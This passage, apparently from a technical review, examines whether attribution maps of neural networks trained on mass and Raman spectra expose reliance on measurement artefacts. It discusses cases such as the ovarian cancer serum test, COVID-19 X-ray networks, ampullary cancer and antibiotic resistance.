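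MS/MS could test this guess. If the three peaks are versions of one peptide, a fragment should be 16 units heavier for each extra hydroxyl group it contains, while fragments without an extra group should have the same mass in every version. The sequence read from the fragments would then show whether the peptide comes from collagen.

Even a positive result might not mean that the network has found a marker of cancer cells, because a collagen peak could reflect the amount of connective tissue in each core. Using only spectra from marked tumour areas would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Kriegsmann and colleagues did this in their 2020 study, yet one of their top eight peaks, at m/z 1234.7, came from collagen, and they could not rule out that cells in the neighbouring stroma had produced it.

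## Whether maps expose reliance on measurement artefacts

A researcher can learn more from a peak in an unexpected place than from one at a known marker, because the unexpected peak gives them something to investigate. But they first have to recognise that the place is unexpected, which was easy for the wide oscillation in the lung–pancreas map and would be much harder for a single narrow peak. The artefact's shape therefore largely determines whether someone who doesn't already suspect it can find it from a map.

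### The shapes that artefacts leave

A linear classifier shows how an artefact gets into a map. Write Δₖ for the difference between the two classes' average intensities in bin k, and σₖ for the standard deviation within a class. If the bins vary independently, linear discriminant analysis gives bin k a weight proportional to Δₖ/σₖ². Multiplying by the standard deviation, as Behrmann and colleagues did, gives a map of roughly this form:

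sensₖ ∝ Δₖ/σₖ

The map has the shape of the difference between the classes, whatever caused that difference. In real spectra, neighbouring bins vary together, which can distort the map's shape, but the formula is a useful guide.

If one class has a higher baseline, Δₖ has the same sign over hundreds of m/z units and the map shows a broad band. A matrix cluster or contaminant that is more common in one class changes Δₖ only at its own masses, so the map shows narrow peaks like those of a peptide.

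A calibration error is more distinctive. Let p(m) be the intensity of a peak at position m, and suppose that every peak in one class lies a small distance δ too far to the right. The intensity at m is then p(m − δ), and the difference between the classes is

p(m − δ) − p(m) ≈ −δ p′(m)

For a bell-shaped peak with height h, centre c and width s, this becomes

−δ p′(m) = δh (m − c)/s² × exp(−(m − c)²/2s²)

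The difference is negative to the left of the centre, zero at the top and positive to the right. Its magnitude is greatest at a distance s on either side of the centre, where it is about 0.61 δh/s. For a peak 100 units high with s = 0.15 m/z units, a shift of 0.03 lowers the left flank by about 12 units and raises the right flank by the same amount. At m/z 1400, that shift is 21 parts per million, well within the errors that Föll and colleagues found after recalibrating their spectra.

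| Artefact | Shape in the map | What else could produce it | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted baseline | broad band of one sign | a network that subtracts the background to remove noise | compare the average background of the two classes |
| Calibration error | negative and positive flanks around many peaks | at a single peak, a second peptide of nearly the same mass | compare the positions of tall peaks in the two classes |
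| Matrix ion or contaminant | narrow peak | a real biomarker | measure the pure matrix, or identify the peak by MS/MS |

Summing the map over a whole peak cancels the positive and negative flanks, so methods that score entire zones of a spectrum or smooth the map can hide a calibration error.

A broad band of sensitivity can also be too low to notice. Suppose a marker peak has a scaled sensitivity of 1 and each of 10,000 background bins has a scaled sensitivity of 0.001, so the background looks flat on a plot. If the marker differs between the classes by one standard deviation, it moves the score by 1. A baseline difference of 0.2 standard deviations in every background bin moves the score by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 2. The classifier then relies more on the artefact than on the marker, even though the marker's peak in the map is a thousand times as high.

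One remedy is to multiply each raw derivative by Δₖ before adding up the values in a window:

Σₖ Δₖ ∂f/∂xₖ

Multiplying the derivative at each bin by Δₖ, the difference between the classes' average intensities there, and summing over a window estimates how much that window contributes to the difference between the classes' average scores. The flanks of a shifted peak no longer cancel, because the derivative and Δₖ have the same sign on each side. A bin that the network uses only to cancel noise contributes zero, because its average is the same in both classes. But a contaminant still looks like a biomarker, and so does a baseline shift if the network detects it from a few bins and ignores the rest.

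### The blood test for ovarian cancer

In 2002, Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a mass spectrum of blood serum could reveal ovarian cancer, even at an early stage. They used SELDI, a relative of MALDI in which a coated chip first binds one class of proteins from the serum. A search program selected a handful of the 15,154 m/z values in each spectrum and classified new samples by the intensities at those values. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004) recount in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum* that, in the validation samples, the test correctly classified all 50 cancers and 47 of 50 healthy women, and labelled all 16 samples from women with benign disease as neither cancer nor normal.

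The group put its spectra online and later added two more data sets. The second came from running the same samples on a different type of chip. The third came from new samples, 162 from women with cancer and 91 from women without it. The group published a rule that classified all of these new samples correctly.

Sorace and Zhan (2003), in *A data review and re-assessment of ovarian cancer serum proteomic profiling*, analysed the third data set with a standard rank test at each m/z value. The classes differed with a p-value of one in a million or less at 3,591 values, compared with an average of 0.015 expected by chance. The strongest differences were below m/z 500, a region that some laboratories discard as noise. One of the values that best distinguished the classes was m/z 2.79, which corresponds to a mass below that of a helium atom. No protein or metabolite is that light, so Sorace and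 Zhan attributed the difference to the instrument.

Baggerly, Morris and Coombes found that the intensities at m/z 2.79 and 245.2 were enough to separate the 253 samples perfectly. In the first data set, they found that the spectra of the benign samples closely resembled those from the other type of chip, which suggests that the laboratory changed its procedure partway through. The test may have identified the benign samples by this change. They also found that the five m/z values selected on the second data set did not separate cancer from normal in the third.

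The original group replied that it had mixed cancer and control samples at random on the chips. In *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) point out that the group later stated the opposite about the third data set on its own website. They also report that 18 m/z values chosen at random separated cancer from control samples in that data set almost perfectly. At 13 of the 18 values that other researchers had selected on the second data set, the difference between cancer and controls reversed direction in the third, which should not happen with a real marker of ovarian cancer.

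A rank test revealed the fault without a map or a classifier. A map could have shown only whether a particular network used the faulty region. The published rule was easy to inspect because it used only seven m/z values, two of them below 500. For a network trained on the whole spectrum, a large sensitivity at m/z 2.79 would have been an obvious warning.

But the network might not have used that value. In Sorace and Zhan's plot, the intensities at m/z 2.79 lie between 4.1 and 4.8, while those at 245.5 range from about 20 to 100. A network trained on unscaled intensities tends to learn from the inputs that vary more, and there were thousands of other values in each spectrum. Sorace and Zhan built one rule using only m/z values above 2000, and it misclassified four of the 253 samples. If the network had relied on the same region, its map would have looked plausible but been falsely reassuring,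 because, as Baggerly and colleagues argue, a difference in handling that leaves a trace at m/z 2.79 should be expected to affect the rest of the spectrum too.

One peak in the suspicious region, at m/z 435, had a plausible biological explanation. It was higher in the cancer samples, with an average intensity of 33 against 25.5. Sorace and Zhan report that earlier research had linked ovarian cancer to lysophosphatidic acid, a family of fatty signalling molecules, and had found increased signals at m/z 433 to 437. A researcher comparing a map with known markers could have counted this peak as a match. However, Baggerly and colleagues found no clear separation there in the second data set.

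The women with cancer were also older than the controls, with a mean age of 60 against 47. Age and menopause could change the levels of real proteins in the blood. A network that relied on those proteins would produce narrow peaks at the correct masses in the sensitivity map, and their shape would not show that they reflect age instead of cancer.

### Finding an artefact without a warning

People who already know about an artefact can look for it in the map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help people detect artefacts they don't already know about. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and recognising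 dog breeds.

The researchers first confirmed that the networks relied on the planted signal by adding it to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the network switched to the signal's class. A network counted as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

They then measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. A score of 1 means the two are identical, and scores between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity. For bone age with the hospital tag, plain gradient maps of faulty networks scored 0.65. Maps of sound networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.56 on tagged images, so the tag stood out almost as much when the network didn't use it. For the blurred background, maps of faulty networks scored only 0.21.

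Another comparison used X-rays without the tag, as a researcher who had never noticed the tag might do. The gradient maps of faulty and sound networks had a similarity of 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such maps would not alert anyone to the fault, but 0.37 is weak similarity by their own scale, so the maps did differ. In practice, though, a researcher usually has no sound network for comparison and would not know which differences matter.

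They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. They warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
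|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people didn't reject the faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. Its median rating was 3 with a map and 4 without one, so the maps had some effect, but a 3 means undecided, and the warning didn't lower it further. People tended to reject the model only when they had both a warning and scores for named concepts, one of which could be the planted signal itself.

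*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, is more optimistic. Its subtitle states that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations.

Averaging maps over the training spectra avoids one difficulty in these experiments. An artefact that helped a network learn the training data must be present in some of those spectra, so the average includes cases that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over from images to other kinds of data. Still, their participants knew what a dog looks like, whereas few people know what every peak in a tumour spectrum should look like.

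*Feature salience* tests the same question more directly, using watermarked pictures. The researchers trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had the watermark; in another, half of each did. Networks trained on the uneven version had an AUC of 0.92 on test pictures with the same imbalance, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. This drop revealed the networks' reliance on the watermark, which the maps hardly showed. The maps gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whichever version the network was trained on. Whether the watermark had been a confounder or noise explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in its importance.

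A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures, which is closer to a baseline shift. When brightness stopped indicating the class, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64. Yet the importance that four of the five attribution methods assigned to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, and very little on the training data.

These results are stronger evidence against methods that multiply by the input than against plain gradients, which the study did not include. When the researchers recoded the pictures so that dark pixels had high values, one common form of layer-wise relevance propagation gave the watermark less importance than it gave the same area without the watermark.

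### COVID-19 networks at other hospitals

Maps were more useful to DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), who already had evidence of a fault when they computed them. They studied networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Such networks were often trained on data in which all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another, much like tumour types on separate microarrays. The team trained networks on data of this kind, which did well on unused images from the same sources. On images from other hospitals, accuracy fell by half, according to an announcement by the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the three worked. The announcement doesn't specify the measure of accuracy.

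Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that some maps highlighted the lungs and others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image, suggesting that the networks had used these features. The researchers confirmed the role of the text by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image and rerunning the networks. They also trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive, and the networks under study usually classified the altered images as positive.

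A map on its own could easily have reassured the researchers. Janizek told the Allen School that such a system might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems only become clear over many images. Testing at other hospitals revealed a problem, as testing at a second laboratory did in Etmann and colleagues' study, but it couldn't identify the cause, because accuracy could also have fallen due to a different mix of patients or a different machine. The maps narrowed the possibilities enough for the researchers to test one by editing the images.

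The team also trained networks on images from a single region, which should have contained fewer confounders, but those networks lost accuracy on outside data too. So data from similar sources may still contain artefacts.

### Checks that don't need a map

Ordinary test data often share the training data's artefacts, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also notes. A few other checks take little effort because they use spectra the laboratory already has.

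The simplest check is a rank test at every m/z value. It takes no training, and any differences it finds in empty or unstable parts of the spectrum are grounds to suspect an artefact. It can miss artefacts that appear only in combinations of bins, such as a change in the ratio of two intensities.

Baggerly and colleagues recommend a negative test, which is to try classifying samples from regions where no biological signal should exist. For MALDI spectra of peptides, a researcher could use the bins halfway between the peptide peaks. Near m/z 940, for example, most singly charged peptides appear close to half-integer values such as 940.5, so the bins near 940.0 should contain mainly background. If a classifier trained on those bins alone reaches a balanced accuracy of 80%, the classes differ in something other than their singly charged peptides. The difference could be an artefact, but dense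 tissue might also alter the background, and doubly charged peptides have isotope peaks half a unit apart, so some could fall in these bins. Even so, the result would be a good reason not to trust the full classifier yet.

A researcher can also train a classifier to predict the measurement run. It should learn from tumours of one type only, because otherwise it could identify the run by recognising the disease, and the test should use new patients from the same runs. If it does no better than chance, the runs probably don't differ enough to matter. High accuracy means that each run leaves a recognisable trace, but the diagnostic network may not use it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites similar findings for clinical models, which often encode a patient's age or sex, though this doesn't always lead to unfair predictions.

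Splitting the test data by a suspected cue is a more direct check of the diagnostic network. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites an example from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in X-rays that showed a chest drain and 0.770 in those that didn't. Chest drains are a treatment for collapsed lungs, so the network did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. However, the researcher has to think of the drain before making this split. Spectra can be split by run or site without knowing which peak is at fault, but only if each run or site includes both diagnoses.

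Testing on a different kind of sample can help when the runs don't. Janßen, Boskamp and colleagues, in *Robust subtyping of non-small cell lung cancer whole sections*, trained classifiers for the two main lung cancer types on microarrays and tested them on ordinary whole slices of tumour. A neural network classified 99.0% of the spectra correctly and linear discriminant analysis 98.3%. Both classified every slice correctly, so neither can have depended mainly on a peculiarity of the microarrays. However, the researchers used other whole slices to choose the classifiers' settings, so this kind of sample was not entirely new.

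A map takes little computation compared with these checks, but it is harder to find someone who can recognise that a peak doesn't belong there. The checks can indicate a problem without that expertise, and the map can then help locate the part of the spectrum responsible. Without the checks, a map that shows no suspicious peaks is weak evidence that a network doesn't rely on artefacts.

### Comparing maps with one another

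Some newer methods rely less on expert inspection. Achara and colleagues train three networks: the diagnostic network being tested, one that learns the same diagnosis from balanced data, and one that predicts the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. They then rank the image regions by their average importance to each network. If the tested network's ranking is closer to the attribute network's than the balanced network's ranking is, the tested network is probably using the attribute. They report that, for face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, this measure changes with how strongly the attribute and the diagnosis are associated in the training data.

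The same comparison could work for spectra, with the measurement run as the attribute. It would find an artefact that looks like a biomarker, because a matrix peak that distinguishes the runs would rank highly for both networks. But someone has to suspect the run first. The method also needs balanced data, which don't exist if every run contains only one tumour type.

Another approach is to look for unusual groups among the explanations of individual samples. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes methods of this kind and applies its own framework to medical images and electrocardiograms. Grouping can reveal a shortcut that the network uses for only a few patients, which averaging over all patients would dilute.

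*Explainable Deep Learning Framework for SERS Bio-quantification* (2024) groups explanations of predictions made from a form of Raman spectroscopy that uses metal particles to strengthen the signal. The network estimated the amount of serotonin in artificial urine that also contained dopamine and epinephrine. Its average error was only 0.15 micromoles per litre on combinations of concentrations absent from the training data. The researchers explained each prediction with LIME, sorted the explanations into six groups and compared each group with the spectra of the pure substances. Three groups matched serotonin, but one matched dopamine (cosine similarity 0.98) and another matched epinephrine (0.97).

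A likely reason is that dopamine and serotonin concentrations had a correlation of about −0.78 across the six urine mixtures that contained all three substances. A network could therefore use a strong dopamine signal to predict low serotonin, which would fail in patients whose levels don't follow that pattern. It could also be subtracting dopamine's contribution from overlapping peaks, which would be legitimate. Adding dopamine to a sample while keeping serotonin constant would distinguish these explanations, since a network that only corrects for the overlap should give the same output.

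## What clinical and proteomic studies have found with such maps

Since the lung tumour study, researchers have applied attribution methods to spectra of tumours, blood and bacteria. They usually compare the highlighted peaks with published markers, and few test the peaks in any other way. Most use SHAP, random masking or Grad-CAM, in which the gradient stops at an inner layer of the network, rather than the derivative of the output with respect to the spectrum. A 2026 study of ampullary cancer and a Raman study of a bacterial toxin are exceptions.

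### Sparse and consistent peaks in ampullary cancer

Jensen and colleagues trained networks to distinguish cancerous from non-cancerous tissue in 19 patients with ampullary cancer. A pathologist marked 26 cancerous and 15 non-cancerous regions, which yielded 235,587 spectra. Pathologists can make this distinction without a network. They find it hard to tell the subtypes of the cancer apart, a task Jensen and colleagues left to later work.

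The network has three fully connected hidden layers. Convolutional networks and transformers did worse in preliminary trials, which the researchers attributed to overfitting on so few patients. They used three-fold cross-validation, in which each third of the patients serves once as the test set for a network trained on the other two thirds. The table compares the network's balanced accuracy with that of logistic regression on the whole spectrum.

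| Fold | Logistic regression, spectra | Network, spectra | Logistic regression, regions | Network, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 95% | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| II | 60% | 78% | 75% | 93% |
| III | 65% | 60% | 67% | 83% |
| Mean | 73% | 74% | 81% | 89% |

On single spectra, the network was hardly better than logistic regression, and in the first fold it was clearly worse. Its 8-point lead on whole regions depends on a few cases. In the second fold, one misclassified tumour lowered the figure to 93%. But the comparison slightly favours logistic regression, because the researchers chose its settings using the test results.

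To find out what the networks used, they computed integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros, with positive scores favouring cancer. They wanted the scores to be sparse, meaning that only a few m/z values get large scores, and consistent, meaning that the same values stand out in every tissue sample and keep the same sign. They regard scattered scores as a sign that the network has learned random patterns, and sparse scores also give a chemist a list short enough to work through. They listed every m/z value whose score reached at least 20% of the largest score in at least one sample.

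The result was fairly good by these criteria, since the scores were sparse and the lists from the three folds mostly agreed, especially those from the first two. The highest and steadiest scores were at m/z 852.97, which favoured non-cancerous tissue, and at m/z 1106.22, which favoured cancer. The scores at a few m/z values, including 836.99 and 945.11, changed sign between folds. The peaks at 836.99 and 852.97 may come from the same collagen peptide, which would make the sign change at 836.99 odd.

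The sparsity is less informative than it looks, because the researchers trained the networks with a strong 1-norm penalty on the weights. A network trained this way would probably use few m/z values whether those values came from the tumour or from an artefact.

Neither of the two main peaks works as a marker alone. Some cancerous samples had high intensities at 852.97, and some non-cancerous samples had high intensities at 1106.22. A logistic regression that used only the highlighted values did worse than the network. Jensen and colleagues conclude that the network does better because it combines these values non-linearly. That may be right, but besides being linear, the regression lacked the roughly 13,000 other intensities available to the network. The network could be getting much of its accuracy from many values that each fall below the 20% threshold. Training the same kind of network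 on the highlighted values alone would distinguish between the two explanations.

More worryingly, the network tended to classify areas with no tissue as cancerous when it was applied to complete tissue slices. Most of the attribution weight in the maps also pointed towards non-cancerous tissue. Both observations would make sense if the network recognises normal tissue by its peaks and outputs "cancer" when those peaks are missing. The map would then mainly describe normal tissue, perhaps the connective tissue in it, and its peaks would be the wrong place to look for cancer markers. However, the network correctly classified an inflamed area of one slice as non-cancerous, so it doesn't label every departure from healthy tissue as cancer.

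The researchers leave MS/MS identification of the peaks to future work and say it should come before any clinical use, to make sure the peaks are not technical artefacts. Until the peaks are identified, the map can't be checked against known markers the way the lung tumour map was.

### What agreement between folds can rule out

Jensen and colleagues argue that agreement between the folds supports real discriminative features, because each network learned from different data. The argument works against one kind of error only. Suppose that the map from each fold is the sum of three parts: a biological part, a part due to a confounder present throughout the data, and a part due to peculiarities of the patients in that fold's training set. Let B, C and E be the variances of these parts along the m/z axis. If the parts are unrelated, and the last is also unrelated between folds, the correlation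 between the maps of two folds is

r = (B + C) / (B + C + E)

The correlation is 0.8 both when B = 4, C = 0 and E = 1 and when B = 0, C = 4 and E = 1. High agreement means that E is small, but it doesn't help distinguish B from C.

Even E is not fully independent here, because with three folds any two networks share about half of their training and validation patients. A peculiarity of those six or so patients could appear in both maps.

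The study has an advantage over the comparison of lung with pancreas tumours, because cancerous and non-cancerous tissue can lie on the same slice and so go through the same preparation and measurement run. But there were only 15 non-cancerous regions, so at least four of the 19 patients contributed only cancerous tissue.

The scan settings are one possible shared confounder. The instrument's settings differed between some patients, and the researchers aligned all the spectra to the 11 most recent scans. The network's predictions were more confident and less noisy for the newer samples. If the older scans contained a larger share of cancerous tissue than the newer ones, a network in any fold could gain accuracy by recognising the settings. The researchers kept the proportion of cancerous spectra about equal across the splits, but that doesn't balance the settings between the two classes.

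The amount of connective tissue is another candidate, and cross-validation can't remove it. If tumours in every patient contain less of it than the normal tissue beside them, the classifier will rely on the same peaks in every fold.

The data are public, so other groups could run some of the missing tests. They could train only on patients who contributed both kinds of tissue. They could also train on the recent scans, test on the older ones, and check whether 852.97 and 1106.22 keep their signs. Data from a second hospital would be a harder test, because differences in alignment or intensity between samples markedly lowered the network's performance even within this dataset.

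### Grad-CAM on the serum of cancer patients

Raman studies often use Grad-CAM. In their review, Oancea and colleagues cite networks that classify breast cancer subtypes as an example. They warn that attributions can depend on preprocessing, network design and the course of training, and they recommend confirming a candidate marker with independent biochemical, pathological or molecular evidence.

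Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid and precise detection of cancers via label-free SERS and deep learning*, measured blood serum from 30 healthy people, 30 patients with bladder cancer, 30 with adrenal cancer and 20 with acute myeloid leukaemia. They used surface-enhanced Raman spectroscopy (SERS), in which silver particles strengthen the signal. A convolutional network assigned the spectra to the four groups with 98.3% accuracy.

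This accuracy was measured on artificially enlarged test sets. From each set of 22 people, the researchers made 220 spectra, each by randomly mixing three spectra from the same group. Mixing averages out differences between individuals, and an equal mixture of three independent spectra has a third of the original variance. A mixture is therefore probably easier to classify than the spectrum of one new patient.

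The researchers then used Grad-CAM to measure how much each of 17 prominent peaks contributed to the classification. The table shows the largest contribution in each group.

| Group | Peak (cm⁻¹) | Contribution | Molecules that the researchers name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder cancer | 639 | 30.8% | tyrosine |
| Adrenal cancer | 1581 | 16.5% | acetoacetate, riboflavin |
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 1654 | 27.1% | phospholipids, proteins |
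| Healthy | 1581 | 15.9% | the same as for adrenal cancer |

Xiong and colleagues call these molecules the most promising biomarkers for the three cancers. For adrenal cancer, the map hardly supports this, since the peak at 1581 cm⁻¹ contributed almost as much to recognising healthy people. The evidence for tyrosine is better, because its signal was higher in the patients with bladder cancer, as earlier studies had also found. But a t-test had already revealed this difference between the two groups of spectra without the network.

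The percentages add up to 100% across the 17 peaks by definition, so they leave out anything the network used between the peaks. The network received spectra that still contained the fluorescence background, and it could have used that background without any sign of this in the table. The map also can't separate peaks that are close together. Judging by the filter sizes, each position in the last convolutional layer draws on about 80 input values, or 55 cm⁻¹, whereas two of the listed peaks are only 20 cm⁻¹ apart.

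The samples came from two hospitals. The clinician co-authors work in urology at one and haematology at the other, which suggests that the leukaemia samples came from a different hospital than the rest. If so, any difference in how the hospitals handled blood would help the network recognise leukaemia, and that difference could appear in a real protein or lipid band.

### A toxin added on purpose

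Chin, Chang and Chao (2025), in *Interpretable Multiscale Convolutional Neural Network for Classification and Feature Visualization*, were detecting a toxin, so they could add it to samples and see how the spectrum changed, which nobody can do with a patient's disease. They prepared patches of membrane from human cells and treated some with part of the cholera toxin, at 1, 10 or 100 nanograms per millilitre. The controls got the same buffer without the toxin.

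The researchers estimate that at the lowest dose the laser spot contained about 50 toxin molecules. None of the bands they had picked out by eye differed significantly between treated and untreated membranes, but a convolutional network still separated the two with a reported accuracy of 99.2%. The dataset had only 43 spectra per class, and the accuracy also appears to have been measured on mixtures, here of two test spectra from the same class.

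The study is useful mainly because it compares three maps of the same network. One is the plain gradient with respect to the input. The second is Grad-CAM. The third, which the researchers call Grad-AM, uses the gradient at the convolutional layer but keeps it separate for each position. If Aᵐᵢ is the value of feature map m at position i, and y is the output for the class, then

sᵢ = Σₘ sign(Aᵐᵢ) ∂y/∂Aᵐᵢ

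The sign corrects for feature maps in which a peak appears upside down.

The plain gradient and Grad-AM both highlighted bands near 975, 1300, 1360, 1390 and 1685 cm⁻¹, although the plain gradient showed thin lines where Grad-AM showed whole bands. Grad-CAM barely marked most of these bands. Its strongest highlight was a broad region from about 1500 to 1650 cm⁻¹, which the other two maps did not emphasise for treated membranes.

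Chin and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the single weight that Grad-CAM gives each feature map. Suppose a feature map has the values 1, 1 and 4 at three positions, and the derivatives there are 2, 2 and −1. The weight is the mean derivative, which is 1, so the positions score 1, 1 and 4. The third position scores highest, even though a higher value there would lower the output. Several of the network's feature maps had this pattern, with positive derivatives mainly below 1450 cm⁻¹ and negative ones between 1500 and 1650 cm⁻¹.

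Someone who checked the Grad-CAM map against the literature would probably have accepted it, because proteins have a well-known band near 1550 cm⁻¹, the toxin is a protein, and the signal in that region does increase with the dose. The map would still have been wrong about the direction in which the network used that band. The serum study, whose leading peaks for adrenal cancer and leukaemia are at 1581 and 1654 cm⁻¹, uses only Grad-CAM.

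The network was trained only on untreated membranes and the lowest dose, so the higher doses provide independent evidence. At positions with positive Grad-AM scores, the peaks grew taller as the dose rose, which supports the view that they come from the toxin. But the peaks at positions with negative scores grew taller too. The dose series therefore confirms that the highlighted bands are related to the toxin, but it doesn't confirm the signs of their scores. The researchers' explanation is that the negative bands vary more among treated membranes than among untreated ones, which makes them unreliable evidence of the toxin. A plot of the variation along the spectrum broadly fits this. A simpler check would be to test whether the network's score for "treated" rises with the dose.

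They also matched the highlighted positions to amino acids that are common in the toxin. This adds little, because ten amino acids have so many bands that most positions will be within a few wavenumbers of one, and the proteins in an untreated membrane contain the same amino acids.

### SHAP on tissue and plasma

SHAP scores, which compare a classifier's output with and without each input, are common in mass spectrometry because they work with any classifier. Tideman, Migas and colleagues (2021) used them in *Automated biomarker candidate discovery in imaging mass spectrometry data* to search for markers in tissue from mouse pups and rat kidneys. Their classifier was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. For each m/z value, they drew a "SHAP map" of the tissue, showing where that value pushed the classifier towards the chosen class and where it pushed it away.

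Such a picture contains information that an average along the m/z axis loses. If a peak counted towards "tumour" only along the edge of a slice, a researcher would have good reason to suspect the matrix coating. But Tideman and colleagues define importance to include a feature's statistical association with other features. In the earlier three-peak example, the classifier computes A − B and ignores peak C, yet C would count as important because it indicates the height of A. This is acceptable when the aim is to list candidates for further study, as it was here, but it is a drawback when checking which of two peaks a classifier uses.

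Deulofeu, García-Cuesta and colleagues (2025), in *MALDI-TOF MS and Machine Learning Explanations*, applied SHAP to classifiers trained on blood plasma spectra. They had 225 samples from patients with COVID-19 and 50 control samples, reduced each spectrum to 191 values, and trained three kinds of classifier, including a neural network. The best classifiers separated patients from controls with an AUC of 0.97.

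Several of the m/z values with the highest SHAP scores matched proteins that other groups had linked to severe COVID-19: 13,763 matched transthyretin, 11,399 matched serum amyloid A2, and values between 8,700 and 8,910 matched apolipoproteins. All were matched by mass, and the researchers suggest MS/MS as a next step. Matching was sometimes loose at such high masses. For a peak at 14,017, which they chose by comparing spectra rather than by SHAP, the nearest candidates were 16 and 75 units heavier, and they acknowledge that the peak is difficult to assign.

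The controls are a bigger problem than the masses. Their samples dated from 2019, before the pandemic, so they had been frozen for longer than the patients' samples, and nobody had recorded the donors' ages. The patients were also in hospital, and serum amyloid A rises in many kinds of inflammation, so a classifier that relied on it might be detecting acute illness in general. When Deulofeu and colleagues compared COVID-19 patients who had needed intensive care with those who had not, the AUC fell to 0.75. Severity is harder to detect than infection, so the drop doesn't prove that the first result depended on storage or hospital treatment. Still, a fair test would use patients admitted with other infections in the same months.

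The researchers also ran a principal component analysis on the SHAP scores of all samples. The samples formed clearer groups than they did with the raw spectra, which the researchers count as an improvement. But SHAP scores add up to the classifier's output, so if the classifier separates the groups, the scores will tend to separate them too, whatever the classifier relies on.

### Serum from several hospitals

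*DeepMSProfiler* is a method for raw metabolomic data, which record small molecules such as sugars and lipids instead of peptides. In *An end-to-end deep learning method for mass spectrometry data analysis* (2024), it classified 859 serum samples from more than one hospital, taken from people with lung adenocarcinoma, people with benign lung nodules and healthy people. The AUC was 0.99, and the accuracy for early-stage cancer was 96.1%.

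Its explanations appear to come from RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of the input and records the network's output. A position's score is the average output over the runs in which it stayed visible. RISE needs no gradient and can detect the effect of removing a whole signal, but it shares the weakness of other masking methods that the network has to classify inputs unlike any real sample.

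The researchers combined several networks partly to get rid of what they call background-category phenomena, which probably refers to a class that a network assigns by default. A network can sort samples into three classes by learning the signals of two and putting everything else in the third. The map for the third class then shows little. The ampullary cancer network may have such a default class, since it tends to classify empty areas as cancerous. Comparing the maps for all classes side by side would help reveal it.

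The method links the highlighted signals to networks of metabolites and proteins related to the disease. This is more informative than looking up one mass at a time, but it still only compares the signals with existing knowledge. The mixture of hospitals is a better safeguard, provided each hospital contributed all three groups.

Other networks for raw data come with no explanation of their predictions. *LCMS-Net* describes one that takes the full output of liquid chromatography, which separates molecules by how fast they pass through a column before the mass spectrometer measures them. The network detected colon cancer with an F1 score of 97.3% and scored 65.5% on determining causes of death. *LCMS-Net* says that it isn't yet possible to tell which metabolites matter for a prediction, and proposes using RISE to identify them.

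### Resistance, species or strain

Hospitals already use MALDI spectra to identify bacteria. The same spectra might also show whether the bacteria resist an antibiotic, about a day or two before a culture does. For *Direct Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from clinical MALDI-TOF mass spectra using Machine Learning* (2020), Weis, Cuénod and colleagues collected 303,195 spectra from four Swiss laboratories, together with 768,300 resistance results. They trained logistic regression, decision trees and a neural network, and interpreted the predictions with Shapley values, which SHAP estimates.

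They also measured how well a classifier could predict resistance just by recognising the species, since some species are resistant to a given antibiotic far more often than others. With all species together, the spectra gave an AUC above 0.80 for 31 of 42 antibiotics, but they predicted resistance significantly better than the species name alone for only 22. For the other 20, a map would probably highlight real bacterial proteins, at the right masses, that are unrelated to resistance.

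The researchers avoided this by training a separate classifier for each species, and the AUCs were then lower. The best was 0.80, for oxacillin resistance in *Staphylococcus aureus*. The AUC for ceftriaxone resistance was 0.74 in both *Escherichia coli* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. Classifiers also did worse at laboratories other than the one that supplied their training data.

Later studies report much higher figures. *The Evaluation of Machine Learning Models Using Matrix‐Assisted Laser Desorption* (Fordham, 2026) reviews 23 studies of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, most of them on resistance to carbapenems, a different group of antibiotics, with AUCs consistently above 0.90. One reason for caution is that resistant bacteria in a hospital often descend from the same strain, which spread there, and a classifier could recognise that strain by any of its proteins. This is the species shortcut on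 a smaller scale, and training on one species doesn't remove it.

Testing a classifier on data from other places makes it less likely that it is recognizing strains instead of resistance. *End-To-End Deep Learning Explains Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025) reports AUCs between 0.93 and 0.99 for a convolutional network that takes almost raw spectra, and the results held up at other times and places. The researchers also used feature attribution to look for ways to improve the method. But successful strains spread between hospitals, so a peak that predicts resistance in several places could still mark a strain.

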